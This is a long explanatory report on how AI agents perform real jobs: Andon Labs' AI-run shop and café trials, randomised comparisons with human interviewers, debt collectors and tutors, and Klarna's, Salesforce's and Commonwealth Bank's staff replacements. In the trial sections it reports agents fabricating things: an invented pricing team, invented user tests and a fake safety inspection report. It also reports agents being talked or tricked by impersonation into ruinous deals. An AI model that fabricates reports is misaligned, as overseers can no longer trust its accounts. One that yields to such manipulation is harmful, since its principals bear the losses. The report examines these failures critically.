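Five months later, an SFGate reporter found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon. The clerk wasn't allowed to sell him a soft drink, so he had to order it from Luna by telephone, and Luna misheard the brand as "lollipop". Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes his account, which puts the shop's remaining money at $60,000. At $8,000 a month, that would run out about a year into a three-year lease, or later if much of the early spending went on fitting out the shop.

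The agent, Luna, gave a more cheerful account in *On Running a Real Business*. After 13 days, it wrote that revenue was growing and that it made most decisions without human input, referring only problems such as broken tools to its human "Board". This is weak evidence, since other agents in Andon Labs' trials have made things up about how they work. When Petersson asked one agent who checked that its prices were fair, it described a pricing team and then invented names for all four members.

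In June, Petersson said that AI does better the simpler the operation is (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The results so far fit this, since only the vending business has made money. But the vending machines also had captive customers, many of them AI enthusiasts, and no shopfront to rent.

### Failures that take weeks to appear

Some of the agents' worst problems would never show up in an afternoon's test. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent that works for weeks produces far more text than fits, so it can no longer use older messages and decisions unless it saves them and looks them up later.

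Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks Mona, the café's AI agent, placed many of its orders because it lost track of earlier ones that were no longer in its context window. The café ended up with 6,000 napkins, and with 3,000 rubber gloves for only a few employees. If ten customers a day used one napkin each, the napkins would last about 20 months. On other days Mona ordered bread too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

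Memory can't explain everything Mona bought. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' report that Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When staff objected, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. An experienced café manager would have known this, and anyone in the kitchen could have seen that it had no stove.

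Forgetting a rule about staff had more serious consequences. Luna had written an attendance policy for the shop but lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the decision.

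At that rate, a manager who acted after the fifth late arrival would have done so by about the seventh shift. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. But Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training for months, and had said in its April post that it would work with a struggling employee before considering dismissal. Its leniency may therefore have been partly a management style, or the same tendency to please people that led Claudius to give discounts. Either way, the dismissal is poor evidence that an agent can manage staff unaided, because the process needed one intervention to start and another to finish.

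Agents also failed to keep resolutions that had been written down. An employee pointed out to Claudius that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all its customers worked there. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days, a reversal that a test ending with the announcement would have missed.

A gullible agent also loses more money over time, because customers can build on what worked before. One of Andon Labs' agents offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked to buy $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 with the credit he was buying. Andon Labs counts this as a loss of $49,000, though the agent later asked the company for advice and eventually cancelled orders from the promotion.

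Not all such failures are the model's fault. The chat system originally showed agents only a user's name, which let somebody copy an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuade an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. A human shopkeeper who saw only a name might have believed the impersonator too, though the price would have made them suspicious. Showing agents a unique ID for each user would help prevent this trick, but it wouldn't have stopped the Journal's forged document.

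Other agents lacked initiative. In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up, HurumoAI, and staffed it with AI agents, including its chief executive and head of technology. The agents could send emails, use Slack and make phone calls. In his *Wired* article *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives* (2025), Ratliff wrote that they did nothing unless prompted, for example by a message or a calendar entry. They were also hard to stop once they had started. When he joked about a company outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages about it and used up the credit he had bought to run them.

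After about three months, with help from a human programmer, the company had a working prototype of a website that procrastinates on its users' behalf. Ratliff's trial was also material for a podcast, and he used ordinary commercial software that others could improve on. In Project Vend, for example, Claudius later had a tool for setting itself reminders. Reminders help an agent carry out its plans, but are less likely to help it notice an opportunity, such as a customer willing to pay $100 for soft drinks.

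Errors can also accumulate when an agent's output becomes part of its later input. Ratliff's head of technology told him about user tests and faster performance on phones, none of which had happened. Each agent kept a written memory of its work, so inventions like these went into the memory and the agent later treated them as facts, whereas an employee who lies in a report usually remembers the truth.

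Conversations between agents can drift in a similar way. Claudius and its AI boss sometimes exchanged messages all night and ended up writing about "eternal transcendence". In another of Andon Labs' trials, customers were asking for refunds that only people could issue, and the company's staff were slow to respond. The AI boss described the delay as a nuclear apocalypse and created a series of meaningless notes and tasks. Each dramatic message made another more likely, and the messages did not get the customers their refunds.

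Employees adapted to the agents. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk, Felix, to remove it. He told *IEEE Spectrum* that he sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. He described the job as "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off. In Stockholm, the baristas put Mona's oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

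When staff adapt to an agent, it is hard to tell whether a trial measures the agent's performance or theirs. If a clerk ignores the agent's bad instructions, the shop's results make the agent look better than it is. Over a longer period, the clerk might also stop following the good instructions.

### No human manager to compare with

New cafés run by people often lose money in their first months too. Without a similar human-run café for comparison, nobody can tell how much of Mona's losses the AI caused. The location, the rent and the shop's concept could all matter more than who manages it. A person with Luna's budget might also have failed to make a profit selling candles and board games.

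A fair comparison would include a human manager with the same budget, the same kind of premises and the same amount of help, as well as a person who works remotely and sees the shop only through cameras and messages. If the remote manager also ordered eggs for a kitchen with no stove, working remotely would be at least part of the cause. If only the AI made that mistake, there would be much stronger evidence that the AI itself was at fault.

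Comparing AI and human managers would take more than one pair of shops. Suppose that monthly profits at similar shops have a standard deviation of $3,000, and that an AI manager earns on average $3,000 a month less than a person would. Researchers would need about 16 shops of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many shops would be expensive, but a company could feasibly run the trial with vending machines, assigning those in its offices at random to human and AI managers. The trial would need fewer machines if each one switched between managers, but customers who had learned to demand discounts from the AI would probably try the same with the person.

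A comparison over time can also mislead. GPT-5.5 took over a café that already had equipment, supplier accounts and a large supply of napkins, so its first months could look better than Gemini's even if its decisions were only equally good. It also started after many curious customers had visited, which could make it look worse. Running both models in the same weeks at different sites would separate these effects from the quality of the model, but Andon Labs has only one café.

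The model in a long trial can also become outdated before the trial ends. Luna was still using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August 2026, when Anthropic had much stronger models. Replacing it would show more about what current AI can do, but the trial would no longer show how one model manages a shop over three years. Keeping one shop on the original model while updating another would show both, but would cost twice as much.

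Publicity is harder to control for. It attracts pranksters and visitors who want to see an AI manager, some of whom buy a candle while others leave with a free sticker. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, argues that the shop has no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs. Researchers could advertise the human-managed shop as AI-run too, so that both attracted the same crowd, but that would deceive customers.

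### The case for trials as early warning

The organisers run these trials to study autonomy and safety rather than to estimate how profitable an AI manager would be. Anthropic wanted to know whether models could work for days or weeks without people stepping in. Andon Labs aims to expose safety problems before they cause widespread harm. Its founders told Observer in *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that they expect AI-run businesses to arrive whether or not Andon Labs runs any.

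A single site is much better suited to showing that a failure can happen, because one occurrence is enough. When Petersson asked an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for a safety inspection report that didn't exist, the agent invented one, reporting no fire hazards and linking to a made-up file. From that one case, an employer can conclude that it shouldn't rely on such an agent for safety records, at least without checking them. The pranksters also help here, because they find weaknesses without being paid. Andon Labs acknowledges that they make the trials less realistic but considers this worthwhile for now.

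Not seeing a failure is much weaker evidence than seeing one. Andon Labs reported in 2025 that none of its agents had refused to let people shut them down. If seven machines each ran for six months (42 machine-months) without a particular failure, its true rate could still be as high as about 7% per machine per month. At that rate, a company with a thousand machines would see about 70 such failures a month.

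Researchers have used a similar approach for assignments with a defined end. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues recommend giving an agent a long, messy real-world task and closely examining what it does, instead of averaging scores over many tasks. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one human intervention, which they considered avoidable. A single trial can't show how often agents would succeed, but it suggests that Apple may soon have to review a large number of apps made this way.

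In a longer assignment, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. The work took about two weeks and cost $20,000, and the resulting compiler could build the Linux operating system. Toward the end, new features and repairs often broke parts that had worked. Unlike Mona, which had to wait for a barista to complain, these agents could use extensive automatic tests to find out when something broke.

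Trials that give early warnings can burden people who never agreed to take part. Willison objects to Andon Labs' trials because suppliers and officials also have to deal with the agent's mistakes. The company could reduce this burden by having a person approve messages to outsiders, as it did when an agent tried to email MIT about licensing algorithms for its vending business. But each approval makes the trial a weaker test of what the agent would do alone. Andon Labs has accepted that trade-off for employees. It formally employs everyone who works in the San Francisco shop and guarantees their pay, so Luna can't dismiss anyone unless a person agrees.

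In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other organisations hand a business over to its agents. The company hopes this will allow far more trials than it could run itself, in many more kinds of business. If some of those organisations have several similar branches and leave half under human managers, Pion could also provide the comparison with human managers that the café and shop trials lack.

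## Randomised comparisons of AI and human workers

The café and shop trials had no human manager to compare the AI with. A randomised comparison avoids this problem by randomly assigning customers, applicants or cases to an AI or a person. Firms can do this fairly cheaply when their work comes in thousands of similar pieces, such as phone calls or interviews. One large field study found that AI did slightly better than people at interviewing job applicants, and another found that it did much worse at collecting debts.

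### What random assignment estimates

An applicant can't have the same first interview with both a recruiter and an AI, so nobody ever sees both outcomes for one person. But if chance decides who gets which interviewer, two large groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. The difference between their average outcomes then estimates the average effect of using the AI:

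effect = Ȳ(AI) − Ȳ(human)

Here Ȳ is the average outcome among everyone assigned to that kind of worker, such as the share who received a job offer. People who hang up on the AI or get disconnected still count in the AI's average, because an employer using the AI would lose them too.

The formula also averages over easy and hard cases, and over good and bad employees. An effect of zero could mean that the AI does as well as the staff on every case, or that it does better on routine cases and worse on difficult ones. An AI that matches the average employee may still do worse than the best one.

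Letting people choose their interviewer would bias the comparison. In the interview experiment described below, a third group of applicants could choose, and 78% of those who did picked the AI. Those who picked the AI scored lower on a language test than those who picked a person (3.14 against 3.37 out of 6). A firm that compared these two groups might have blamed the AI for weaknesses the applicants already had.

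### Replacing a worker or assisting one

Many field experiments give workers AI as a tool. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), for example, Alibaba randomly gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 new customer service staff. Such experiments compare workers who have AI with workers who don't, so they don't measure how well an AI would do the job in a worker's place. Even a large gain from assistance is not evidence that an AI could do the work alone. On GDPval, GPT-5 lost most of its comparisons with professionals, but OpenAI estimated that it would still have saved them time.

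Some trials fall between replacement and assistance. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi randomly connected pupils in UK schools with either a human tutor or an AI whose messages a tutor checked before they were sent. Pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time after sessions with the AI, against 60.7% after sessions with a tutor alone. Tutors sent 74.4% of the AI's messages unchanged. They most often intervened because the AI kept asking questions after a child had lost patience, and the trial can't show how much pupils would have learned without the tutors' corrections. In a similar Alibaba trial in 2024, described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), staff supervised an AI on some customer chats and handled the rest themselves.

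### Job interviews

The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. It received about 70,000 applications between March and June 2025. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomised the 67,056 eligible applicants into three groups: 40,103 were assigned to a voice AI, 13,557 were assigned to human recruiters, and 13,396 could choose between the two.

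The AI, a voice agent called Anna, told applicants at the start that it wasn't human. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

| Outcome, as a share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
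|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 1.0 (0.5–1.6) |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 1.0 (0.5–1.4) |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 0.8 (0.4–1.2) |

In relative terms, AI interviews increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. Retention rose because more applicants started the job, since about 82% of those who started stayed for a month in both groups (626 of 763 after human interviews and 2,172 of 2,653 after AI interviews).

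Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted and scored them slightly higher than their own, 2.01 against 1.90 on a three-point scale. It seems more likely that the human interviews had led recruiters to reject some suitable people than that recruiters were more lenient after AI interviews. Lower hiring standards would probably have meant that the additional hires quit sooner or performed worse, but a later version of the paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports no decline in the hired workers' productivity.

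The AI did better even though about 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI and technical problems disrupted another 7%. PSG's recruiters had not expected this result. In a survey, 48% predicted lower retention after AI interviews and only 13% predicted higher.

The experiment replaced recruiters only in interviewing, and they still did the rest of the job. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, they needed about twice as long to review an AI interview as one led by a person, so the firm lost some of the 10 to 20 minutes it saved on each full interview. Jabarian later took an unpaid advisory post at PSG, but the researchers had registered their plan in advance and the firm had no role in the analysis.

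### Debt collection

A large online lender in China uses both AI and people to phone borrowers who have missed a payment. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied an experiment that the lender runs every month on borrowers who are late for the second time. The lender takes a random 10% of these cases, leaving out the smallest debts, and splits them in half. People make all the calls to one half. AI calls the other half from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and people take over on the sixth.

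The table shows how much less the lender had collected from the half that AI called first. The figures are percentages of the overdue payment, with later repayments discounted because the lender could have lent the money out again.

| Days overdue | Shortfall when AI called first |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 2 points |
| 30 | 0.8 points |
| 360 | 0.7 points |

Human callers therefore recovered most of the loss within days, but never all of it. The final shortfall was small, about 8 yuan ($1) on a typical overdue payment of 1,128 yuan. However, borrowers whom AI had called first were one to two percentage points more likely to miss each of their next twelve payments.

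Choi and colleagues checked whether any poor first call does lasting damage. Inexperienced human callers collected 1.1 points less than senior ones on the first day of calls, but the gap disappeared within days. This suggests a problem specific to AI, but the evidence is not conclusive. Even the inexperienced callers did far better than the AI, and a person who performed as badly as the AI might have done just as much harm.

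Another comparison shows what happens when people never take over from the AI. The lender's AI callers keep debts with principal of 300 yuan (about $42) or less, while people take over larger debts by the sixth day. A borrower who owes 299 yuan should be much like one who owes 301, so a sudden difference in repayment at the threshold is probably due to the caller. AI had collected 9 percentage points less after a month and about 5 points less after a year. The gap was larger for borrowers with poor credit scores, who presumably had to be persuaded rather than just reminded.

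AI callers collected less money than people, and after Choi and colleagues subtracted callers' pay, the AI matched people only on smaller debts. They left out the cost of recruiting and managing staff and the cost of developing the software. Including the first would favour the AI, while including the second would favour people.

### Why AI did better at interviews than at collecting debts

An interviewer's main task is to get the same useful information from every applicant, and people do this inconsistently. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Jabarian and Henkel argue that when a firm spreads interviews over many recruiters, differences in how they conduct them make applicants harder to compare. An AI that asks everyone about the same topics reduces these differences. The applicants also wanted the job, so they had a reason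 to cooperate with either a human or an AI interviewer.

Borrowers usually know they owe money, so the caller has to persuade them to pay. A promise helps because people dislike breaking their word. On the first call a borrower answered, AI callers were 21 percentage points less likely than human callers to obtain a promise to pay.

Promising to pay also seemed to matter less when the caller was an AI. Borrowers who promised a person they would pay were 25 percentage points more likely to pay by the end of the day than those who spoke to a person and made no promise. For calls from AI, the difference was 13 points. These figures fit the idea that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine, but borrowers chose whether to promise, so the figures don't prove that promising caused them to pay.

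The technology also differed. The debt calls date from 2021 to 2023, when the lender's AI sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script. If a borrower shouted at it, it moved on to its closing words. Anna used a large language model and could respond to what an applicant had said. The human debt callers also had more reason to try hard, since the lender paid them partly by how much they collected. They called each borrower 29% more often than the AI did on the first day, but Choi and colleagues estimate that the longer gaps between the AI's calls explain only a small part of its shortfall.

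Another study of debt collection found the opposite. In *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, AI collectors outperformed human ones by 49% to 94% when the emotion they displayed suited the situation. Borrowers in those experiments weren't told that the caller was an AI, whereas the Chinese lender's callers had a synthetic voice that people easily recognised. A promise to an AI may have felt just as binding if borrowers thought they were making it to a person. AI may therefore be able to collect debts well as long as borrowers don't know they're talking to one. An experiment that used one modern voice agent and randomised only whether borrowers were told it was an AI would test this directly.

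### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

The best-known experiment on disclosure, *Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), studied more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls offering to renew a loan. The researchers randomised whether a chatbot or a person called, and whether customers learned at the start that the caller was a chatbot. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. Disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

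The chatbot was equally competent whether or not customers knew it was a chatbot, but those who knew became curt and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was weaker if the disclosure came later in the call, or if the customer had used AI before. Far more people have used AI since then, so the effect is probably smaller now.

Anna also disclosed that it was an AI, and only about one in twenty applicants refused to continue. But the applicants had asked for a job, while Luo's customers were answering unsolicited calls, and people may mind a machine less when they want something from it. The European Union's AI Act has required AI systems that talk to people to identify themselves since August 2026, so the results for undisclosed AI now have little practical value for firms that operate there.

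### Newer trials in sales, teaching and health coaching

Three more recent trials concluded that AI did about as well as people. Finding no difference isn't enough to support that conclusion, because a small trial can easily miss a large difference. Researchers therefore decide beforehand how much worse the AI may do and check whether the data rule out a larger gap. The wider they set this margin, the worse the AI can do and still be judged about as good as people.

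*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, an AI agent that advises visitors to shopping and travel websites. On 20 sites that already had staff answering live chats, visitors were randomly offered a chat with either Javo, which said it was an AI, or the staff. Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those with Javo and 11.20% of those with staff went on to buy, book or leave a useful enquiry. The 95% interval for Javo's rate relative to the staff's runs from 5% lower to 6% higher. A chat cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

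Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo, and nobody registered the trial beforehand. The paper gives the margin as 10% in one place and 7% in another, though the result would meet either. A more important weakness is that the trial compares only visitors who started a chat. The two chat windows looked different, so they may have attracted different people despite random assignment.

The result also depends on which AI the firm uses. Across the study's 100 websites, Javo turned 21.6% more chats into sales or enquiries than GPT-5.2 did with the same tools and chat window. If the gap was similar on the 20 staffed sites, GPT-5.2 would have done clearly worse than the human staff. GPT-5.2 is an old model, and Javo is a fairly small one trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations.

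*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 2,383 students to an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor on a video call, or no tutoring. All the students took practice versions of the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, before and after. Scores rose about 6 percentage points more with an AI tutor than with no tutoring. They rose 0.6 points less with an AI tutor than with a human tutor (90% interval: 2.2 points less to 1.0 more).

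The trial's margin of 4.1 points was wide enough that an AI could have lost most of the benefit of tutoring and still counted as equivalent, but the data make it unlikely that AI tutoring lost much more than a third of the benefit. AI met the margin in mathematics but not in the verbal section. No group practised alone, so some of the gain may have come simply from doing practice questions. Handshake AI, where the research took place, funded the study.

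*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) assigned 368 adults at risk of diabetes to an AI programme or a human lifestyle coach. After a year, 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the coached group had met a combined goal for weight, exercise and blood sugar. The results are consistent with a true success rate up to 8.2 percentage points lower for the AI group, which would mean about a quarter fewer people meeting the goal.

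The AI programme was an app that people could open at any time and that sent personalised messages every day, while the human coaches held 16 weekly sessions and then less frequent ones. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports that 93.4% of people started the AI programme and 63.9% completed it, compared with 82.7% and 50.3% for the human-led programme. Convenience may have made up for weaker coaching. Requiring the AI to hold weekly meetings like a human coach would have removed that convenience.

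All three trials compared AI with people who were available to do the work. Many firms have nobody answering customers at night, so for them the alternative to AI is no service. One experiment in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) compared an AI agent with an automatic reply saying customer service was unavailable. A gain over that reply is useful to the retailer, but it doesn't show that the AI could replace a human worker.

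### What these experiments leave out

Researchers have mostly run these trials in narrow, high-volume work whose results are easy to count. A lender knows exactly how much each borrower repaid, but there is no comparable figure for how well a manager handled a dispute between two employees. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports Jabarian's caution that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. The outcomes also tend to come soon after the work. A month's retention is a reasonable measure in call centres, where turnover is very high, but a poor one for a job that takes a year to learn.

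Publication is slow compared with AI development. The debt study appeared in 2025 with data on AI callers from 2021 to 2023, and even the interview agent is more than a year old. A poor result may therefore be weak evidence about current models. A good result is more likely to still apply, unless customers' attitudes to AI get worse.

Many of the AI agents also had human support. Javo could pass a customer to a human, and recruiters made every hiring decision after Anna's interviews. The AI group's average therefore includes some human work, so a firm that dismissed those people might not get the same result.

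Hand-offs also change the work of the staff who remain. When the Chinese lender improved its AI in 2021, the AI collected 3 points more by the fifth day, but the human callers who took over on the sixth collected 3 points less, so the total was about the same. The callers collected less because the better AI had already collected from the easier borrowers, not because they had become worse at their jobs. A manager who looked only at the callers' results might have punished them for the drop.

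*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a similar effect in telemarketing, where an AI made the first contact and human agents tried to close the sale. Because the AI had filtered out uninterested customers, the agents spent more of their time on difficult conversations. The more skilled agents reported more motivation, while the less skilled ones worked more slowly and reported stress. The experiment assigned individual customers rather than whole teams, so it can't show how many agents the firm will still need. Companies' claims about replacing customer service staff rarely include a comparison between teams either.

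The results might also change if every firm used AI. PSG's applicants often apply to several recruitment firms at once, and the AI could interview them much sooner than a person could. Some of the additional job starts may therefore have come from PSG reaching applicants before its competitors did, an advantage that would disappear if the competitors bought the same software. Applicants might also learn which answers work on an AI that asks everyone about the same things. Borrowers who get AI calls from five lenders might stop answering the phone, which would make it harder for human callers to collect debts too.

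## What firms report after replacing staff with AI

A company that replaces staff with AI usually does so everywhere at once, so its reports have no comparison group. But they can cover a longer period and a larger scale than experiments. PSG's interview trial took in applicants for about four months, while Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has used AI to answer its customers since early 2024, at a scale researchers could hardly afford. The companies also have their own money at stake, and may have to rehire people if the service gets worse.

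### Klarna and the work of 700 agents

In February 2024 Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. According to the announcement, published in FF News as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also reported that customers were about as satisfied as with human agents, that repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and that customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

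The two-thirds figure includes chats in which the customer didn't get what they wanted. Repeat inquiries are a better guide to how many problems the AI resolved, because people with an unsolved problem often come back, though some give up. The satisfaction score may overstate how much customers liked the AI, because they could ask for a human, and many of those who disliked the AI may have done so before rating it.

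There are several ways to convert 2.3 million chats into a number of workers. The estimates below assume that a full-time human agent works 160 hours a month.

| Method of conversion | Full-time agents |
|---|---|
| 11 minutes of an agent's time per chat | about 2,600 |
| 11 minutes per chat, with each agent handling three chats at once | about 880 |
| 2 minutes per chat, the AI's speed | about 480 |

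Klarna instead counted how many fewer human agents it had to buy from outside suppliers, and got 700. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the company normally needed about 3,000 agents, all employed by suppliers, and now needed a little more than 2,000. This drop is closer to what an employer cares about than any figure in the table, but it includes any reduction that had other causes. Klarna also predicted savings of $40 million, which Siemiatkowski calculated by subtracting expected spending on suppliers from the amount budgeted. Most of that was a forecast, since the assistant had only just launched.

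If Klarna needed 700 fewer agents out of 3,000, the AI had replaced 23% of them while handling two-thirds of the chats. The assistant probably got the quickest questions. If an agent would need 3 minutes for each chat the AI takes and 15 minutes for each of the others, for example, the AI's two-thirds of the chats would make up only 29% of the work. Some agents may also have spent their time on other channels, such as the phone.

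By November 2025 Siemiatkowski was saying that the AI did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025). The increase from 700 agents could have come from growth in Klarna's business, even if the AI hadn't improved and no more people had left. Klarna reported that the value of purchases made through it grew by 32% in the year to the last quarter of 2025. If customers asked 22% more questions and the AI answered the same share of them, that would account for the increase.

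Klarna had meanwhile begun recruiting people for customer service again. In spring 2025 it wanted to make sure customers could talk to a human, and Siemiatkowski said it had given too much weight to cost in its earlier decisions. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* called this a sharp reversal. Klarna reversed its hiring policy but kept the assistant. It also still had a few thousand outsourced agents, whom it planned to replace with the new recruits, so people had been answering customers all along.

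Klarna made its claim about 700 human agents in 2024 and changed course more than a year later. The agents were never its employees. An undated post by Salesforce, the business software company, gets all three points wrong, saying that Klarna replaced 700 employees in 2023 and hired humans again less than a year later.

### What Klarna spent on customer service

Klarna's accounts are better evidence than its worker equivalents because they show what it spent, though they combine spending on customer service with spending on other operations. The annual figures below come from Klarna's filing to sell shares, which Fintech Takes analysed, and the half-year figures come from Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026).

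| Period | Customer service and operations cost | Equivalent for a full year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | $287 million |
| 2023 | $240 million | $240 million |
| 2024 | $203 million | $203 million |
| First half of 2025 | $102 million | $204 million |
| First half of 2026 | $112 million | $224 million |

The cost fell by $37 million in 2024, close to the $40 million Klarna had predicted. But as Fintech Takes points out, it had already fallen by $47 million in 2023, before the assistant launched. The assistant may have saved nothing if that decline would have continued anyway, but it saved more than $37 million if the cost would otherwise have grown with Klarna's business.

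Other changes make the figures harder to interpret. Klarna's human agents already had an AI tool before the assistant began talking to customers, so AI may also have contributed to the 2023 decline. Klarna sold its checkout business in October 2024, which could have removed some costs from the later figures.

In the second quarter of 2026, Klarna spent 14% more on customer service and operations than a year earlier, while the value of purchases grew by 18%. The cost therefore fell from $1.64 to $1.58 per $1,000 of purchases, but it rose from 46 to 48 cents per active customer. Klarna was still spending far less than in 2022 while running a much larger business, so the reduction has lasted, but there is little sign that it is still growing.

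Klarna's own workforce has also shrunk, and people often link this to its AI assistant. Banking Dive reports that the company had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 and 3,422 two years later. Those totals never included the outsourced agents. Klarna attributed the decline to a decision to cut headcount and to its use of AI, but it had also stopped hiring in autumn 2023 and let people leave, which would shrink the company whether or not AI could do their work. Klarna also had a reason to emphasize AI, since it was reportedly considering a sale of shares when it launched the assistant (Fortune, 2024).

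### Salesforce's conversations and cases

Salesforce replaced support staff with Agentforce, an AI product that it also sells, so its reports also serve as advertising. In a 2025 podcast, chief executive Marc Benioff claimed that the company had cut its support workforce by almost half, or about 4,000 people. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* quotes him as saying that AI and people had each held about 1.5 million conversations with customers.

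Later figures don't fit that account. In April, Salesforce (2026) reported that Agentforce had handled 2.6 million conversations, with a 63% resolution rate and satisfaction scores that matched human agents'. At that rate, about 960,000 conversations went unresolved. Even a resolved conversation may not have saved any labour, because the customer might otherwise have found the answer in a help article.

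A better measure is how many cases still reached support staff. *AI's next act*, a Fortune commentary by two consultants, Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), reports 3 million AI conversations in just over a year. Over a similar period, support cases fell by 8%, or a little more than 170,000, which is about six fewer cases for every 100 AI conversations.

The number of customers also grew, so the AI probably prevented more cases than that. Cases fell by 170,000, or 8%, which implies about 2.1 million the year before. If customer growth would otherwise have raised this by 10%, the AI prevented about 380,000 cases, or 13 per 100 conversations. Most conversations would still have been additional service, such as live chat in languages that Salesforce hadn't covered before, which benefits customers but doesn't replace staff.

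The cut in staff is also much larger than the fall in cases. If the workforce shrank by almost half and cases by 8%, each remaining person would have to handle roughly three quarters more cases. Better tools for staff could explain part of this, and some of the 4,000 may have spent their time on other work. Salesforce says it moved hundreds of support engineers to other roles and didn't replace some of the people who left, but it doesn't reconcile these numbers with Benioff's 4,000.

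Ferrazzi and Smith put the savings at $100 million a year. That is $25,000 for each of the 4,000 jobs, which seems low for technical support staff, at least in the United States. Many of the jobs may have been in cheaper countries, or the cost of running the AI may have reduced the savings. Salesforce also needed people to supervise the AI, so it doubled the size of a team that evaluates the AI's answers, recruiting from the support staff. These new jobs partly offset the ones that Agentforce replaced.

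Even so, Salesforce is the closest of the three cases to a lasting success. More than a year after launch, the AI was still answering customers, the support team was still smaller, there were still fewer support cases, and the company planned to add more languages. Salesforce's overall headcount is a poor guide to how well the AI works, because the company was expanding its sales staff at the same time. *In Sales, We Still Scale* (Roche, 2026) reports that Benioff was not hiring more engineers.

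### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. It planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot that answers customer calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

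But staff say in the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phone. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the 45 job cuts, apologised and let the staff choose whether to stay. In HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank said that it had overlooked relevant considerations in its assessment and that "the roles were not redundant". According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months.

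Both sides could have been right about the calls. If customers make 3,000 more calls a week and the bot takes 2,000 of them, staff answer 2,000 fewer calls than they would have without the bot, but 1,000 more than before. A manager deciding how many people to employ needs to know how many calls are left for staff.

The claimed reduction also looks too small to justify 45 job cuts. In a 38-hour week, 45 full-time staff work 1,710 hours, so 2,000 calls would fill their time only if each took 51 minutes. At 10 minutes each, the calls would occupy about nine people, or perhaps a dozen with breaks and quiet periods. The bank may have cut the jobs because it expected the bot to take more calls later.

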